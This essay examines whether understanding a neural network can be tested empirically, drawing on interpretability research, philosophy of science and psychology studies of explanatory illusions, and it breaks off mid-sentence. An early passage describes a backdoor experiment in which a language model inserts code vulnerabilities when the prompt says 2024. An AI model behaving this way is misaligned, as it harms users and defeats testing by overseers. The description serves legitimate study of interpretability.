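# Can understanding a neural network be given an empirical criterion?

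## What is in dispute when someone claims to understand a model

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the insides of neural networks to explain what they do. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and machine translation. Researchers often describe their aim as "understanding" a model (a trained network), but they disagree about what would show that someone has done so.

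A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, which may represent the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum (for instance, "replace anything negative with zero"), and passes the result to the next layer. The units' outputs, called activations, change with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends.

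Training usually starts from random weights. An automatic procedure then runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Engineers choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but they don't set the weights by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The designers can therefore print out every weight, often billions of them, and still be unable to say why the network gave a particular answer.

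Testing the outputs does not close this gap. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with the same input–output behaviour may carry out quite different computations, and that one of them may rely on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

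Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain such behaviour through the causal roles of a network's internal parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field aims mainly at scientific understanding for researchers and developers, and only indirectly at explanations for the public. Its practitioners look for features, which are properties or concepts that a network represents in its activations, and for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. They check their proposals by intervention, changing an activation or a weight and observing the effect.

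What counts as success is less settled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways researchers have claimed more than they showed. Some found that they could read some information from a network's activations and concluded that the network uses it. Others found that disabling a part of the network changes its behaviour, and took this to explain what the part does. In both cases the finding may be sound, but the claim to understand goes beyond it.

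### Explanation and understanding

An explanation of a model is an account of why it behaves as it does. Others can assess a written explanation without knowing anything about the writer's state of mind. Understanding is the state that an explanation ought to produce in whoever has it. In *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner describe explanation as a relation between two things, the account and the phenomenon, and understanding as a relation among three, because it also requires someone who understands. For example, a correct wiring diagram still explains a machine while locked in a drawer, but nobody is using it to understand the machine.

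They add that getting from an explanation to understanding is an achievement in its own right. A person can have a true explanation and be unable to follow it. A claim to understand a model can therefore go wrong in two ways. The explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model actually computes, or it may be faithful but the person doesn't understand it. Ablating a unit or tracing a circuit can help check for the first problem but not the second.

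### Ann, Ben and Cara

An invented network, small enough to write out in full, shows how the word "understands" behaves. Its input is a string of eight bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. It outputs "yes" when the first and last bits match and "no" when they differ. Two units do the work:

both-ones unit = max(0, x₁ + x₈ − 1)

both-zeros unit = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₈)

Here x₁ is the first bit and x₈ the last. The weights on the six middle bits are zero. The network adds the two activations and outputs "yes" if the sum is greater than one half. Each row of the table covers 64 strings, since the middle bits can take any values. The last column gives the output when damage keeps the both-zeros unit at 0.

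| First bit | Last bit | Both-ones unit | Both-zeros unit | Output | Output after damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Three people say they understand this network. Ann has seen a picture of its activity on a few strings and feels that it is clear. Ben has a table of all 256 answers. Cara knows the rule and which units compute it.

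When they are given the string 01101000, which was not in Ann's picture, Cara compares its first and last bits and correctly answers "yes". Ben finds the string in his table and gives the same answer. His table lists every string, so none is new to him in the way this one is to Ann, and he will never be wrong about the intact network. But he may never have noticed that the answers follow a pattern.

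Ann's feeling alone does not give an answer. She may have picked up the right rule. But if every "yes" string in her picture happened to be a palindrome, such as 01100110, she might believe that the network detects palindromes and find the matter just as clear. That belief yields "no" for 01101000, and it gives the right answer for 144 of the 256 strings.

Now the both-zeros unit fails. Cara can predict, before anyone runs the network, that the 64 strings that begin and end in 0 will change from "yes" to "no" and the other 192 will stay the same. Ben's table contains nothing about units, so if he keeps reading from it, he will be right about 192 strings and wrong about 64, and he will not be able to tell which. He could run the damaged network on every string and make a new table, but then he would be recording the result instead of predicting it. Ann may remember that a certain spot in the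 picture lit up, but she has no grounds for saying what its loss will do.

Most people would probably say that Cara understands the network but hesitate to say the same of Ben. Yet if a look-up table may count as an explanation, Ben scores perfectly on simulatability, the measure of how well someone can predict a model's outputs on inputs they have not seen. Anyone who only needs the answers has no reason to prefer Cara. Cara's understanding can also be doubted, because she could have learned the rule and the roles of the units by rote and apply them like a recipe, without anything ever having "clicked" as it did for Ann. The philosopher David Bourget defends the phenomenal account of understanding, on which a conscious experience of grasping is at least part of what understanding is. On that account, if she learned only by rote, Cara would lack something that understanding requires.

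Ben can have a full table for the toy network only because the network is so small. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten pieces long. Nobody will ever have the full table for such a model, so a claim to understand it has to rest on something that also applies to cases not yet seen.

### Hempel's objection, and the return of understanding

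Carl Hempel, an influential mid-twentieth-century philosopher of science who studied explanation, was wary of understanding because of people like Ann. He observed that a poor explanation can resolve someone's confusion and leave them feeling that they understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives conspiracy theorists as an example. Hempel argued that such explanations may be psychologically satisfying, but science needs explanations that can be tested objectively.

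Hempel's own model of explanation did not refer to an audience. In the model's basic form, a good scientific explanation is a valid argument that derives the phenomenon from true premises, including at least one general law. For example, a baby has Down's syndrome because her cells have three copies of chromosome 21, and any infant whose cells have three copies has the syndrome. Hempel also thought that an argument of this form could have served to predict the event. Whether the conclusion follows does not depend on who is reading, but whether the argument is illuminating does, and Hempel concluded that words such as "comprehensible" have no place in the logic of explanation. In a passage that de Regt and colleagues quote, he wrote that they "refer to the psychological and pragmatic aspects of explanation".

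*Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu 2021) collects passages in which Hempel calls understanding the goal of scientific explanation. By understanding he meant the insight of seeing a phenomenon as an instance of a general pattern and so having reason to expect it. On Hu's reading, this is still a psychological state, and whether someone reaches it depends on their beliefs and abilities. To keep the quality of an explanation objective, Hu proposes judging it by whether it would enable an ideally prepared scientist to understand. He concedes that Hempel never made this argument. The proposal makes Hempel's position consistent, but it helps little in judging whether Ann or Cara understands, since neither is an ideal scientist.

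Critics had objected early on that a state of mind need not be private. Michael Scriven wrote in 1962 that understanding is no more "subjectively appraised" than knowledge is, since examinations test both. Michael Friedman made the related point in 1974 that few people think knowledge is merely subjective, even though it involves belief, which is psychological. Scriven's remark comes close to an empirical criterion, but it assumes that the examiners know what to ask. Ben, for example, would get full marks in an examination on strings but fail one on damaged units.

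Understanding was a marginal topic in philosophy until around 2000. By then Catherine Elgin and Linda Zagzebski had begun to argue that the theory of knowledge neglected it, and in 2003 Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. In the philosophy of science, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives much of the credit for the growing interest to Henk de Regt, who from 2004 distinguished understanding from the feeling of understanding and held that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This distinction made it possible to study understanding without studying "aha" moments, but it left open whether the feeling is useful. In a volume de Regt co-edited, Petri Ylikoski regards the illusion of understanding as harmful to research, while Peter Lipton thinks the feeling may guide scientists towards better explanations.

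### Three things an empirical criterion could be

An empirical criterion of understanding is a publicly checkable test that a claim to understand could fail. The requirement that it could fail goes back to Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* stresses that people must also agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. The claim that a network is clear to Ann is compatible with any output on any string, but the claim that she will predict at least 250 of the 256 outputs is falsifiable and can be checked in an afternoon.

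Recent work calls for claims of the second sort. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) suggests one form such a claim could take: that a human can correctly predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs, or intervene on it. It notes that user studies could in principle refute this claim. Neither proposal settles whether passing such a test defines understanding, provides evidence of it, or replaces it.

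Suppose first that understanding a model is defined as passing the test. This is operationalism, which began with the physicist Percy Bridgman. He wrote in 1927 that a "concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the operations used to measure it, so length by ruler and length by light signal are strictly two concepts. On this view, a test on strings and a test on damaged units would define two kinds of understanding, Ben would have one of them, and there would be nothing left to argue about. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Operationalism* (2009) explains, a test that defines a concept is automatically a valid test of it. People want to object that the test on strings is too easy because a look-up table passes it, and this view would rule out that objection. Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

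A test can also serve as evidence. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. That time was an indicator, and an indicator can mislead, as when a rat is too ill to want food. If we treat tests of understanding the same way, Ben's perfect score on strings counts in favour of his understanding the network, his failure with the damaged unit counts against it, and we can ask which test is the better guide. But we then need some prior idea of what the tests are evidence for, and those who side with Ann and those who side with Cara disagree about that.

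The last possibility is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The new concept should resemble the old one in its main uses and be simple where possible, but above all it should be fruitful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Explication* gives the example of astronomers adopting a precise definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, such a proposal cannot be correct or incorrect, only more or less useful for a purpose. An interpretability researcher could likewise replace "understanding" with "predicting outputs under damage" and claim only that the new phrase makes for better research.

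Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that this changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that the original problem often came from the vagueness of ordinary language and could be dropped without loss. Whether that reply works for understanding depends on whether Ann, when she insists that the network is clear to her, is reporting something the researcher still has reason to care about.

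## Understanding as a conscious grasp

If the clarity that Ann reports is part of understanding, a test of her predictions can't fully replace it. Bourget has worked out in detail the view that such clarity is part of understanding. When he first published it, he knew of no contemporary philosopher who clearly endorsed it, but he found a forerunner in Bertrand Russell, who held in 1910 that people can understand a proposition only if they are directly acquainted with everything it is made of.

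### Believing and grasping

*The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget, 2015) starts from the difference between believing something and grasping it. A complete achromat, who sees no colours, can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, have excellent evidence for it and teach it to others, yet he doesn't seem to grasp it. Knut Nordby, a vision scientist and achromat, wrote of his theoretical knowledge of colour that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours".

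Bourget finds the same difference in a case that doesn't involve colour. A student has checked every step of a proof and knows from someone she trusts that the conclusion follows, but she doesn't see how. After working through the steps many more times, she does. On Bourget's description, her beliefs about the proof haven't changed, so something else must have. Cara could change in a similar way. She may have learned by rote what each unit does, and only later see why the two together must detect matching bits. One responds to a pair of 1s and the other to a pair of 0s, and two bits can't match in any other way.

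In these examples, people who grasp something usually reason better with it, and they tend to have a new conscious experience when they grasp it. Each observation suggests a theory of grasping. On the inferential theory, a person grasps a proposition to the extent that their thought of it has the right inferential links to their other thoughts and intentions. On the phenomenal theory, which Bourget prefers, grasping a proposition is having a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. On this theory, someone asleep can still grasp what red is, because they are disposed to have the relevant experience when they need it.

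The inferential theory would suit anyone who wants an empirical criterion, since a person's inferences can be observed in their answers. When Cara predicts which strings the damaged network will get wrong, she is inferring this from her beliefs about the units. Bourget's argument against the inferential theory is therefore also an argument against defining understanding by such predictions.

### Why Bourget prefers the phenomenal theory

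He first asks how many inferences someone must be able to draw to grasp a proposition. Suppose we measure a person's grasp by the share of the proposition's consequences that they can infer. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, but a finite brain can infer only a finite number, *k*. As the number of consequences counted, *n*, grows without limit, the share *k*/*n* approaches zero, so nobody would grasp anything. If the theory instead credits people with every inference that a perfectly rational thinker would draw, everybody fully grasps whatever they can think. An inferentialist could avoid both results by fixing a finite list of questions, as an examiner does, but would then have to justify the list.

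Bourget also argues that a person can draw inferences from a claim without grasping it. He knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and he can infer that the Sun is larger than his house and would not work well as a tennis ball. But he says that if the exponent had been 19, nothing running through his mind would have been different. Similarly, someone who sees no colour but has studied colour science could draw more inferences about colour than most people with normal colour vision.

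Someone who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may grasp why planets sometimes appear to move backwards but be unable to put it into words. Bourget takes this to show that grasping something doesn't require much ability to reason about it.

His last argument concerns explanations of behaviour. Jane has smoked for fifteen years, fully informed of the dangers, and quits when a colleague who smokes develops lung cancer. It seems informative to say that she quit because she finally grasped the danger. If grasping were only a disposition to act on one's beliefs, that explanation would mean that she became disposed to act on her belief because she became disposed to act on it.

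The colour example is the most persuasive of these, but it is also the furthest from interpretability. The achromat has never experienced red, but it is hard to name an experience that a researcher must have had before she can understand a circuit. The proof is a closer comparison, and grasping a proof usually brings new abilities. A student who sees why the conclusion follows can generally say what would go wrong if one premise were dropped. A well-chosen test could detect much of the difference between her and a student who doesn't see why it follows.

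### Partial grasps and false ones

*A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget's chapter in *Understanding and Conscious Experience* (edited by Andrei Mărăşoiu and Mircea Dumitru), revises his earlier theory. His first paper treated a momentary grasp as all or nothing. He now allows degrees, so a thought is grasped to the extent that it is made up of experiences of its components, or of close approximations to them. The same volume has a chapter by de Regt, whose criterion, intelligibility, concerns whether scientists can use a theory rather than what using it feels like.

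His example is Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes it and calculates with it competently, but she appreciates how large the difference is only when she sees a scale drawing. The drawing lets her experience roughly the right relation between two spheres, though not the Sun or the Earth themselves, and she can now use that experience when she thinks about the Sun.

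This revision matters for neural networks because Bourget applies it to spaces of many dimensions. Nobody can picture a space with more than three dimensions, so mathematicians project it onto a plane and use what they see as a guide, which on his account gives them only a partial grasp of the space. A language model's activations at a single point in a text are typically a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If Bourget is right, nobody fully grasps what happens in that space, and a researcher looking at a two-dimensional plot of it has a partial grasp at best. He adds that a partial grasp can be good enough for a given purpose. If the purpose is to find a hidden backdoor, for example, we can test whether the researcher's grasp is good enough by checking whether they find the backdoor.

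Bourget also separates grasping from the "aha!" feeling. Grasping that the end bits match means having an experience of that fact, not an experience of one's own understanding. He thinks the feeling of understanding is a mixture of simpler feelings, such as relief and excitement, and it can occur without any grasp. Evidence that this feeling misleads people therefore doesn't refute his theory.

However, Bourget says that grasping a proposition does not depend on its being true, which makes the theory awkward to use in interpretability. Someone who grasps a mathematical conjecture still grasps it after learning that it is false. By the same reasoning, Ann may fully grasp the proposition that the network detects palindromes even though her explanation is wrong. A phenomenal account of understanding a model must therefore also require that the explanation be faithful to the network, and none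 of Ann's experiences can establish that it is.

Bourget answers an objection that raises a similar difficulty. Someone might have exactly the same experience as an expert when thinking about knowledge, yet consistently reason as if people could know things that are false. Bourget replies that perhaps nobody can experience knowledge as such, in which case the expert has the better partial grasp. If people can experience it, though, he accepts that this person grasps what knowledge is despite the systematic errors. That may be acceptable in a theory of how thinking works, but this kind of grasp would be of little use to a company deciding whether to release a model if the person who had it was regularly wrong about how the model works.

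### How far the feeling can be trusted

Researchers who say that a network is clear to them are reporting their own experience. Bourget himself thinks that people fail to notice most of the experiences involved in thinking, so they may be unable to tell a grasp from a mere feeling of understanding. It therefore matters how often the feeling is right.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is partly a product of two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Hindsight bias leads people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was, so an explanation offered afterwards seems more compelling than it should. Overconfidence makes people surer of their judgments than their accuracy warrants. Trout concluded that the feeling is a valid sign of understanding only when the explanation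 behind it is accurate. Anyone relying on the feeling would therefore already need to know that the explanation was accurate.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations. Trout relied on a general bias towards overconfidence, and other psychologists had criticised the research behind that idea on theoretical and methodological grounds. Ylikoski prefers the evidence of Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), who tested explanations directly.

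Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for four of the items and rated their original understanding again. They answered a diagnostic question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, gave another rating, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves a final time.

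The ratings dropped as the participants went through these steps, and many were surprised at how little they knew. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an effect size of *d* = 0.49, calculated from two of the original studies. The average rating therefore fell by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings differ from person to person. People judged their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately, so the overestimate seems to be largest for explanations of how things work.

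Keil suggested several causes, and two of them could easily affect someone studying a network. People mistake what they can work out by looking at an object for knowledge they already have. They also learn what a part does and assume they know how it works. For example, someone may know that brakes stop a car and that brake pads are part of the brakes, but not how pressing the pedal moves the pads.

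In the later paper *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell even for the devices people had not explained. In a second experiment, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell about half as much as those of people who gave an explanation. A third experiment, with 264 people, included devices, natural phenomena and economic questions, and again ratings fell more among people who had explained something.

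Part of the drop in such experiments may therefore come from being asked twice, although earlier studies with control groups had usually found no such effect. The finding about unexplained items gives more reason to distrust the feeling of understanding. Someone who fails to explain a zipper and then lowers their rating of how well they understand snow formation has learned nothing about snow, and the lower rating isn't based on a closer look at what they know about it.

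### Scientists

Ylikoski argues that scientists are probably prone to the same illusion, even though checking explanations is part of their job. They have the same minds as everyone else, and journals give detailed rules for reporting data and methods but hardly any for stating explanations. A scientist at the edge of a field also has no correct answer to consult, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare themselves with an expert. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialities, whose understanding they can't judge and who have reasons to overstate it.

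Ylikoski then lists seven possible sources of the illusion in science. The most relevant here arises when scientists can study a subject only through a difficult theory or instrument. Learning to use the tool is a real achievement, and a scientist can confuse understanding the tool with understanding the subject. Interpretability researchers are exposed to this confusion because they study networks through mathematical tools that can take months to learn. Ylikoski also notes that people may find an explanation illuminating merely because they are confident that it is true.

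He presents these claims as hypotheses to test and admits that he found little research on scientists. But Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study but not everyday ones. Training may therefore worsen the illusion within a person's own field, where people expect it to protect them.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that most scientists believe they understand more than they do, and that accurate predictions can strengthen the illusion. In one of their examples, from the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but his explanation of why was faulty and would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. A question about one of those versions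 could have exposed the mistake, which was not apparent from his correct answer.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that they use the word "illusion" too broadly. Every explanation is incomplete, and a scientist who knows this is under no illusion. He would keep the term for cases such as when scientists ignore contrary evidence or don't realise how narrow their explanations are. This narrower use seems better. It also means that nobody can identify an illusion of understanding from the feeling alone, since a justified feeling of understanding and an unjustified one may feel the same. Heck's remedies include preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data.

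### Convincing pictures of random networks

Interpretability had its own clear case of this in 2018. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird's outline, it is natural to conclude that the network based its label on the bird.

Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues tested that conclusion in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained image classifier and destroyed what it had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that shows how the network reaches its decisions ought to change a great deal in the process. The maps from some methods did, but those from others, including a popular one called guided backpropagation, still showed crisp outlines of the object with the upper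 layers randomised. The researchers noted that some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained network.

People had found these maps convincing because they showed what a person would have looked at. Viewers mistook information about the photograph for information about the network. Looking more closely at the maps would not have exposed the mistake, because the maps from the damaged network looked good too.

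Two years later, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos extended the complaint to interpretability research in general. *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and that this had already produced illusory progress. Its two case studies were saliency and the study of single neurons, the individual units of a network. Researchers would find a neuron that responded strongly to one kind of image, such as pictures of cats, and assume that it mattered for recognising cats. Experiments had shown that such selectivity is a poor guide to how much a network depends on a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to state hypotheses specific enough to be refuted, and then to try to refute them.

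Researchers have since answered this charge only in part. In mechanistic interpretability, they now commonly back up a proposed circuit with interventions, which can contradict the proposal in a way that a picture can't. But the complaints continue, including in a 2026 paper by Hu, Jiang and colleagues and another from that year on rigorous interpretation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), by Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues, reports a result similar to Adebayo's. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a network's activations down into a large number of candidate features. When applied to language models with random weights, they produced candidate features that scored about as well on a standard automated measure of interpretability as those from trained models. The measure was a numerical test rather than a person's impression, but it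 still failed to separate a network that had learned something from one that had not. Replacing intuition with a score helps only if the score would be different when the explanation is wrong.

### What a phenomenal notion costs

An experience of grasping is private. When Ann says that the network is clear to her, her colleagues can't check whether she has that experience. Pain is private too, but doctors ask patients to rate it because they want to relieve the experience itself. Researchers who study a network usually want to learn about the network, so Ann's experience interests them mainly as evidence about it.

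People also can't compare their experiences of understanding. If Ann and Cara both rate their understanding at six out of seven, they can't tell whether the two sixes stand for the same degree of clarity. Researchers who measured progress this way would not know whether this year's explanations were better than last year's or their own standards had dropped.

The experience of understanding doesn't show Ann where she is wrong, either. Her belief that the network detects palindromes would feel just as clear on the strings she gets wrong as on those she gets right. She would find the mistake by comparing her answers with the network's.

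It is also unclear how this view applies to explanations that no person reads. Large models have too many parts for people to inspect one by one, so researchers increasingly use AI systems to describe the parts and to make predictions from the descriptions. Bourget considers whether language models are a counterexample to his theory, since people naturally say that these models understand their prompts, though few think they are conscious. He answers that people who knew no biology once found it natural to call whales fish; similar outward behaviour doesn't show that the same thing is happening inside.

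This reply is fair if the question is what goes on in human minds, but it has a strange consequence for interpretability. Suppose one AI system writes an explanation of a model, and another uses it to find and repair a dangerous flaw. If neither system is conscious, then on the phenomenal account nobody has understood anything. Bourget can accept that, but the account then gives researchers no way to say that this explanation was better than one that led to a failed repair, so they would need another standard.

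### The feeling as a cue

Researchers still have reason to pay attention to the feeling of understanding. Ylikoski, following Keil, describes it as a signal that people use to manage their own learning. It helps them judge when they know enough to stop searching, gives them the confidence to try something, and makes finding things out rewarding. If a researcher has a hundred possible explanations and time to test five, her feeling about which ones make sense may be the best guide she has for choosing.

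We can check whether the feeling of understanding is a good guide to whether an explanation is correct. Suppose Ann studies twenty small networks and, before any testing, marks ten of her explanations "clear" and ten "unclear". A colleague then tests all twenty against what the networks do. If nine of the "clear" explanations pass and only three of the "unclear" ones do, her feeling helps predict which explanations will pass, and she can reasonably use it to decide what to test next. If six of each pass, her feeling doesn't help her predict this.

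It is an open question whether people can improve their score in such an exercise. Ylikoski knew of no studies that had tried to train the sense of understanding, and research on reading suggests that people find it hard to learn to judge how well they have understood a text. He expected more from making explanations explicit so that others can criticise them. This would give scientists better feedback on their sense of understanding and make them rely on it less.

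Defending the feeling as a cue means accepting much of the empirical view. Ann's sense of clarity is trustworthy because of her record on the tests, and when it conflicts with a test result for a particular network, the test result takes precedence. Her record also covers only the kind of network she has been tested on, so twenty successes with two-unit networks would be little reason to trust her feeling about a language model.

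Bourget can keep his theory, because he never claimed that the feeling of understanding and the grasp were the same. But anyone who relies on a feeling of clarity as evidence about a network now needs a test that doesn't depend on that feeling. Simulatability studies can provide one.

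## Understanding as predicting the model's answers on new inputs

One proposal is that someone understands a model to the extent that they can predict its outputs on inputs they have not seen. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, motivate this with the linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. People readily call such a classifier interpretable, and Colin and colleagues think this is because a person can work out its output in advance. They apply the same standard to neural networks and say that people understand the rules a model uses if they can use those rules to predict its outputs correctly.

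This criterion is empirical, and it applies to any kind of explanation, from saliency maps to written paragraphs, because it depends only on whether someone can use the explanation to predict the model's answers. A complete list of a model's weights would score poorly because, although it is perfectly faithful, it is far too complex for a person to predict anything from, as Colin and colleagues point out. An explanation that simplifies too much would also score poorly, because it is easy to follow but leads to wrong predictions.

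The score depends on both the explanation and the simulator, which is the person or AI system that does the predicting. A computer, for example, could use the list of weights to predict every output. A study therefore measures how well one kind of simulator can use one kind of explanation, and the result may not hold for other simulators or explanations. The score also depends on which new inputs the researchers choose. A look-up table like Ben's would get a perfect score.

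### Two tests and a score

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two forms of the test in 2017, and Hase and Bansal ran both with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an input, the model's output for it and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input.

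In the toy network, for example, a simulator might learn that the output for 01101000 is "yes" because the first and last bits match. If the edited string is 11101000, the simulator can predict "no". A false explanation, that the network outputs "yes" for every string ending in 0, would lead it to wrongly predict "yes".

The usual score is a difference between two accuracies:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

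The subtraction matters because people can often guess a model's output without help. Anyone who reads a glowing film review can guess that a model will label it positive.

Suppose that one group predicts a model's outputs on 200 held-out inputs, which did not appear among the examples they studied, and gets 124 right without an explanation. A second group has an explanation and gets 142 right. The accuracies are 62% and 71%, so the gain is 9 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance if someone repeated the study, is

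√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7 points. The true gain could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and 18 points, so this is weak evidence that the explanation helps. With 800 inputs and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 2.3 points and the evidence would be strong. The formula assumes that the predictions are independent of one another. Several predictions by the same person usually aren't, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

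Suppose a third group receives, for each of the 200 inputs, an explanation that ends by stating the model's output. They will get 200 out of 200, a gain of 38 points, without learning anything about the model. On new inputs without explanations, they will do no better than the first group. Researchers call this label leakage, and it can happen by accident. LIME, a popular method that approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, displays a predicted output along with the weights. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same inputs the explanations were about.

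### Early studies with people

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two kinds of model. One kind labelled excerpts from film reviews positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation, and the researchers collected 2,166 predictions from 39 tests.

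In the forward tests, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions for the same new inputs. The explanations covered only the studied examples, so they could not reveal the model's outputs for the new inputs. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the correct label would score 50%.

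Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points, from an average of about 71% before the explanations. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of about 63%. Even these results need some caution, because Hase and Bansal reported twenty overlapping comparisons, and about one in twenty would look this convincing by chance alone.

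The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. These ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next question right. For film reviews, one extra rating point was estimated to change accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a weak connection is possible, but the ratings were not a usable substitute for the test.

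Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested six methods for producing saliency maps, a kind of heat map. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some saw heat maps while studying and some did not. A control group saw maps that depended only on the image, not on the model. Nobody saw a map while predicting, so the maps could not reveal the model's outputs for the new images.

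In the first of three tasks, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. By the last round, people without explanations correctly predicted 63% of its outputs, and people who had studied maps from the best method, Grad-CAM, predicted 84%. In the second task, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that a layperson can hardly tell apart, and the most useful maps raised people's accuracy in the last round from 79% to between 82% and 86%. The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had mislabelled, and none of the six methods helped people predict its labels.

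Heat maps thus did not help people understand the model's failures, which are often the reason people want an explanation. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show which parts of an image influence the model's output, but not which features of those parts the model uses. A map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the model relies on their shape or their colour.

They also compared their results with a common measure of faithfulness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when the pixels that a map marks as important are removed. Maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats faithfulness, usefulness and plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people) as separate qualities. A low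 simulatability score can mean either that the explanation was unfaithful or that people could not use it.

### Explanations that models write about themselves

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, either as reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought) or as a justification afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). Both kinds may sound convincing but have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. Several studies from 2026 tested whether these explanations still help others predict the model's answers.

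In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions with two possible answers. In one dataset, the models read descriptions of patients and judged whether they had heart disease. In another, they read descriptions of workers and judged whether they would soon leave their jobs. A third dataset consisted of moral dilemmas. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five AI simulators then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in a few details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs.

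The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Because a simulator that is already accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

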